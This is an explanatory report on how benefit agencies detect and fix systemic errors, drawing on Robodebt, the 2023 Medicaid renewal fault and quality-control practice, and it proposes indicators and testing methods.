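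Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with averages. The government compared the fortnightly income people reported while on benefits with a fortnightly average of their annual income from tax records. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The annual total of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone whose income varied during the year could receive a demand for money they did not owe. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

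Staff could see the fault in Robodebt, and some frontline staff warned their managers, according to evidence heard by a royal commission that reported in 2023. Before the scheme, compliance officers had often asked employers for pay records, but under Robodebt the person had to find old payslips or accept the debt. Officers could reduce a debt when someone produced payslips, but they could not stop the income averaging. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals also set aside debts based on averages. The department did not appeal these rulings and kept using the method. An agency that loses several appeals for the same reason should treat the losses as evidence of a faulty rule.

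The 2023 Medicaid fault arose in renewals, which many states had automated. Before asking for a renewal form, a state must try to renew each person's coverage with data it already has. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so the data may show that a child still qualifies when a parent's case needs more information. The faulty systems checked the household as a unit, sent the whole family a form and, if nobody returned it, ended coverage for everyone.

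When software wrongly ends a child's coverage during an automatic renewal, no worker has reviewed the case first. A worker who opened it later would see that the family had not returned a form, so the error would look like the client's. If a parent called, the worker could restore that child's coverage, but the software would still end the next child's. Federal officials wrote to every state in August 2023, telling them to check their systems, and by late September nearly half a million people were due to regain coverage. One test case, with a parent above the adult income limit and a child below the child limit, would have revealed the fault before any child lost coverage.

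Frontline staff need a way to report a suspected rule fault separately from an error in one case, and the report should go to someone who can stop the process. Three reports of the same fault from different offices could trigger a replay in the test system within a week. The agency can hold the affected notices while it investigates, because a delayed demand does much less harm than a wrong one.

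### From QC findings to fixes

An agency learns from QC only if the findings reach people who can act on them. Federal rules keep QC reviewers apart from eligibility workers. U.S. Digital Response reports that too much separation lets the same errors recur, and that states that share trends without compromising QC's independence are "seeing results", but it gives no figures.

The agency can share patterns without sharing cases. A monthly summary might say that unreported second jobs account for the most error dollars, or that errors rise after a household moves. Several precautions protect the sample:

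- QC staff release the summary only after the state has finished its reviews for that month, and they leave out case details.
- They do not publish a breakdown that would identify individual cases. An office with about 20 sampled cases a year may have only one or two with errors.
- Managers receive the findings but do not ask reviewers to reconsider them outside the formal process.
- Supervisors use QA reviews, not QC results, to coach individual workers.

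The IRS manual similarly bars managers from using national quality results to evaluate individual employees and requires separate reviews for that purpose.

A small group from policy, training, software and QA could meet monthly to decide how to fix each error pattern, starting with the costliest. For each one, the group would replay some similar QA cases to identify the cause, then assign the fix to a named person and set a date to measure the error again. It should close the item only if the error has become less common, a step TIGTA found missing at the IRS.

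Software changes can take months, so staff may need a temporary instruction, such as "delete the old rent before entering the new one". The agency should withdraw the instruction once the software is fixed, because following an outdated workaround can cause new errors. It also has to find and correct the cases the fault has already affected, as North Carolina did.

In a state where counties run the program, someone also has to take the findings to local offices. North Carolina's quality improvement staff, who are former county workers, visit each of the state's 100 county departments every month. A senior state official said in a U.S. Digital Response webinar that these visits had been critical to building trust.

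### Faster indicators than the yearly rate

The official error rate arrives too late to guide these decisions. In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues say a state's own figures usually lag by two to three months, although the Florida reports that WLRN described run about six months behind.

Zielinskie and colleagues recommend tracking errors, processing times, workloads, and the effects on staff and clients. Each measure can be misleading on its own.

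| Indicator | How soon it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in randomly chosen QA reviews | Weekly | It falls if reviewers miss more |
| Share of flagged cases with an error | Weekly | It falls if errors become rarer, but also if the flags get worse |
| Waiting time for reported changes | Daily | Staff can shorten it by closing reports without reading them |
| Denials for missed interviews or documents | Monthly | It counts ineligible households as well as eligible ones |
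| Decisions reversed on appeal | Monthly | Many wrongly denied households never appeal |
| Caseworkers who leave | Quarterly | Pay and local job markets also affect it |

Zielinskie and colleagues advise states to concentrate on errors above the federal tolerance, because smaller ones rarely affect the official rate. This makes sense for choosing cases to review, but it is a poor rule for finding software faults. A fault that underpaid 50,000 households by $20 a month would deprive them of $1 million a month but would hardly change the error rate. An agency should therefore investigate small errors that recur in the same amount.

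Zielinskie and colleagues suggest testing a change by applying it at random, for example by using a new method of choosing cases for review on odd case numbers and the old method on even ones. They think one or two weeks might be enough, which is realistic for detecting a large difference in what reviewers find. If 200 reviews under each method find errors in 20% and 30% of cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall in the overall error rate is much harder to detect. To have a good chance of confirming a drop from 8% of cases to 7%, an agency would need to review about 11,000 cases in each group.

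An agency that cannot randomize a change can introduce it in some offices first and compare them with those still waiting, or compare results with a baseline from before the change. The baseline comparison is the weakest method, especially for a change made in October.
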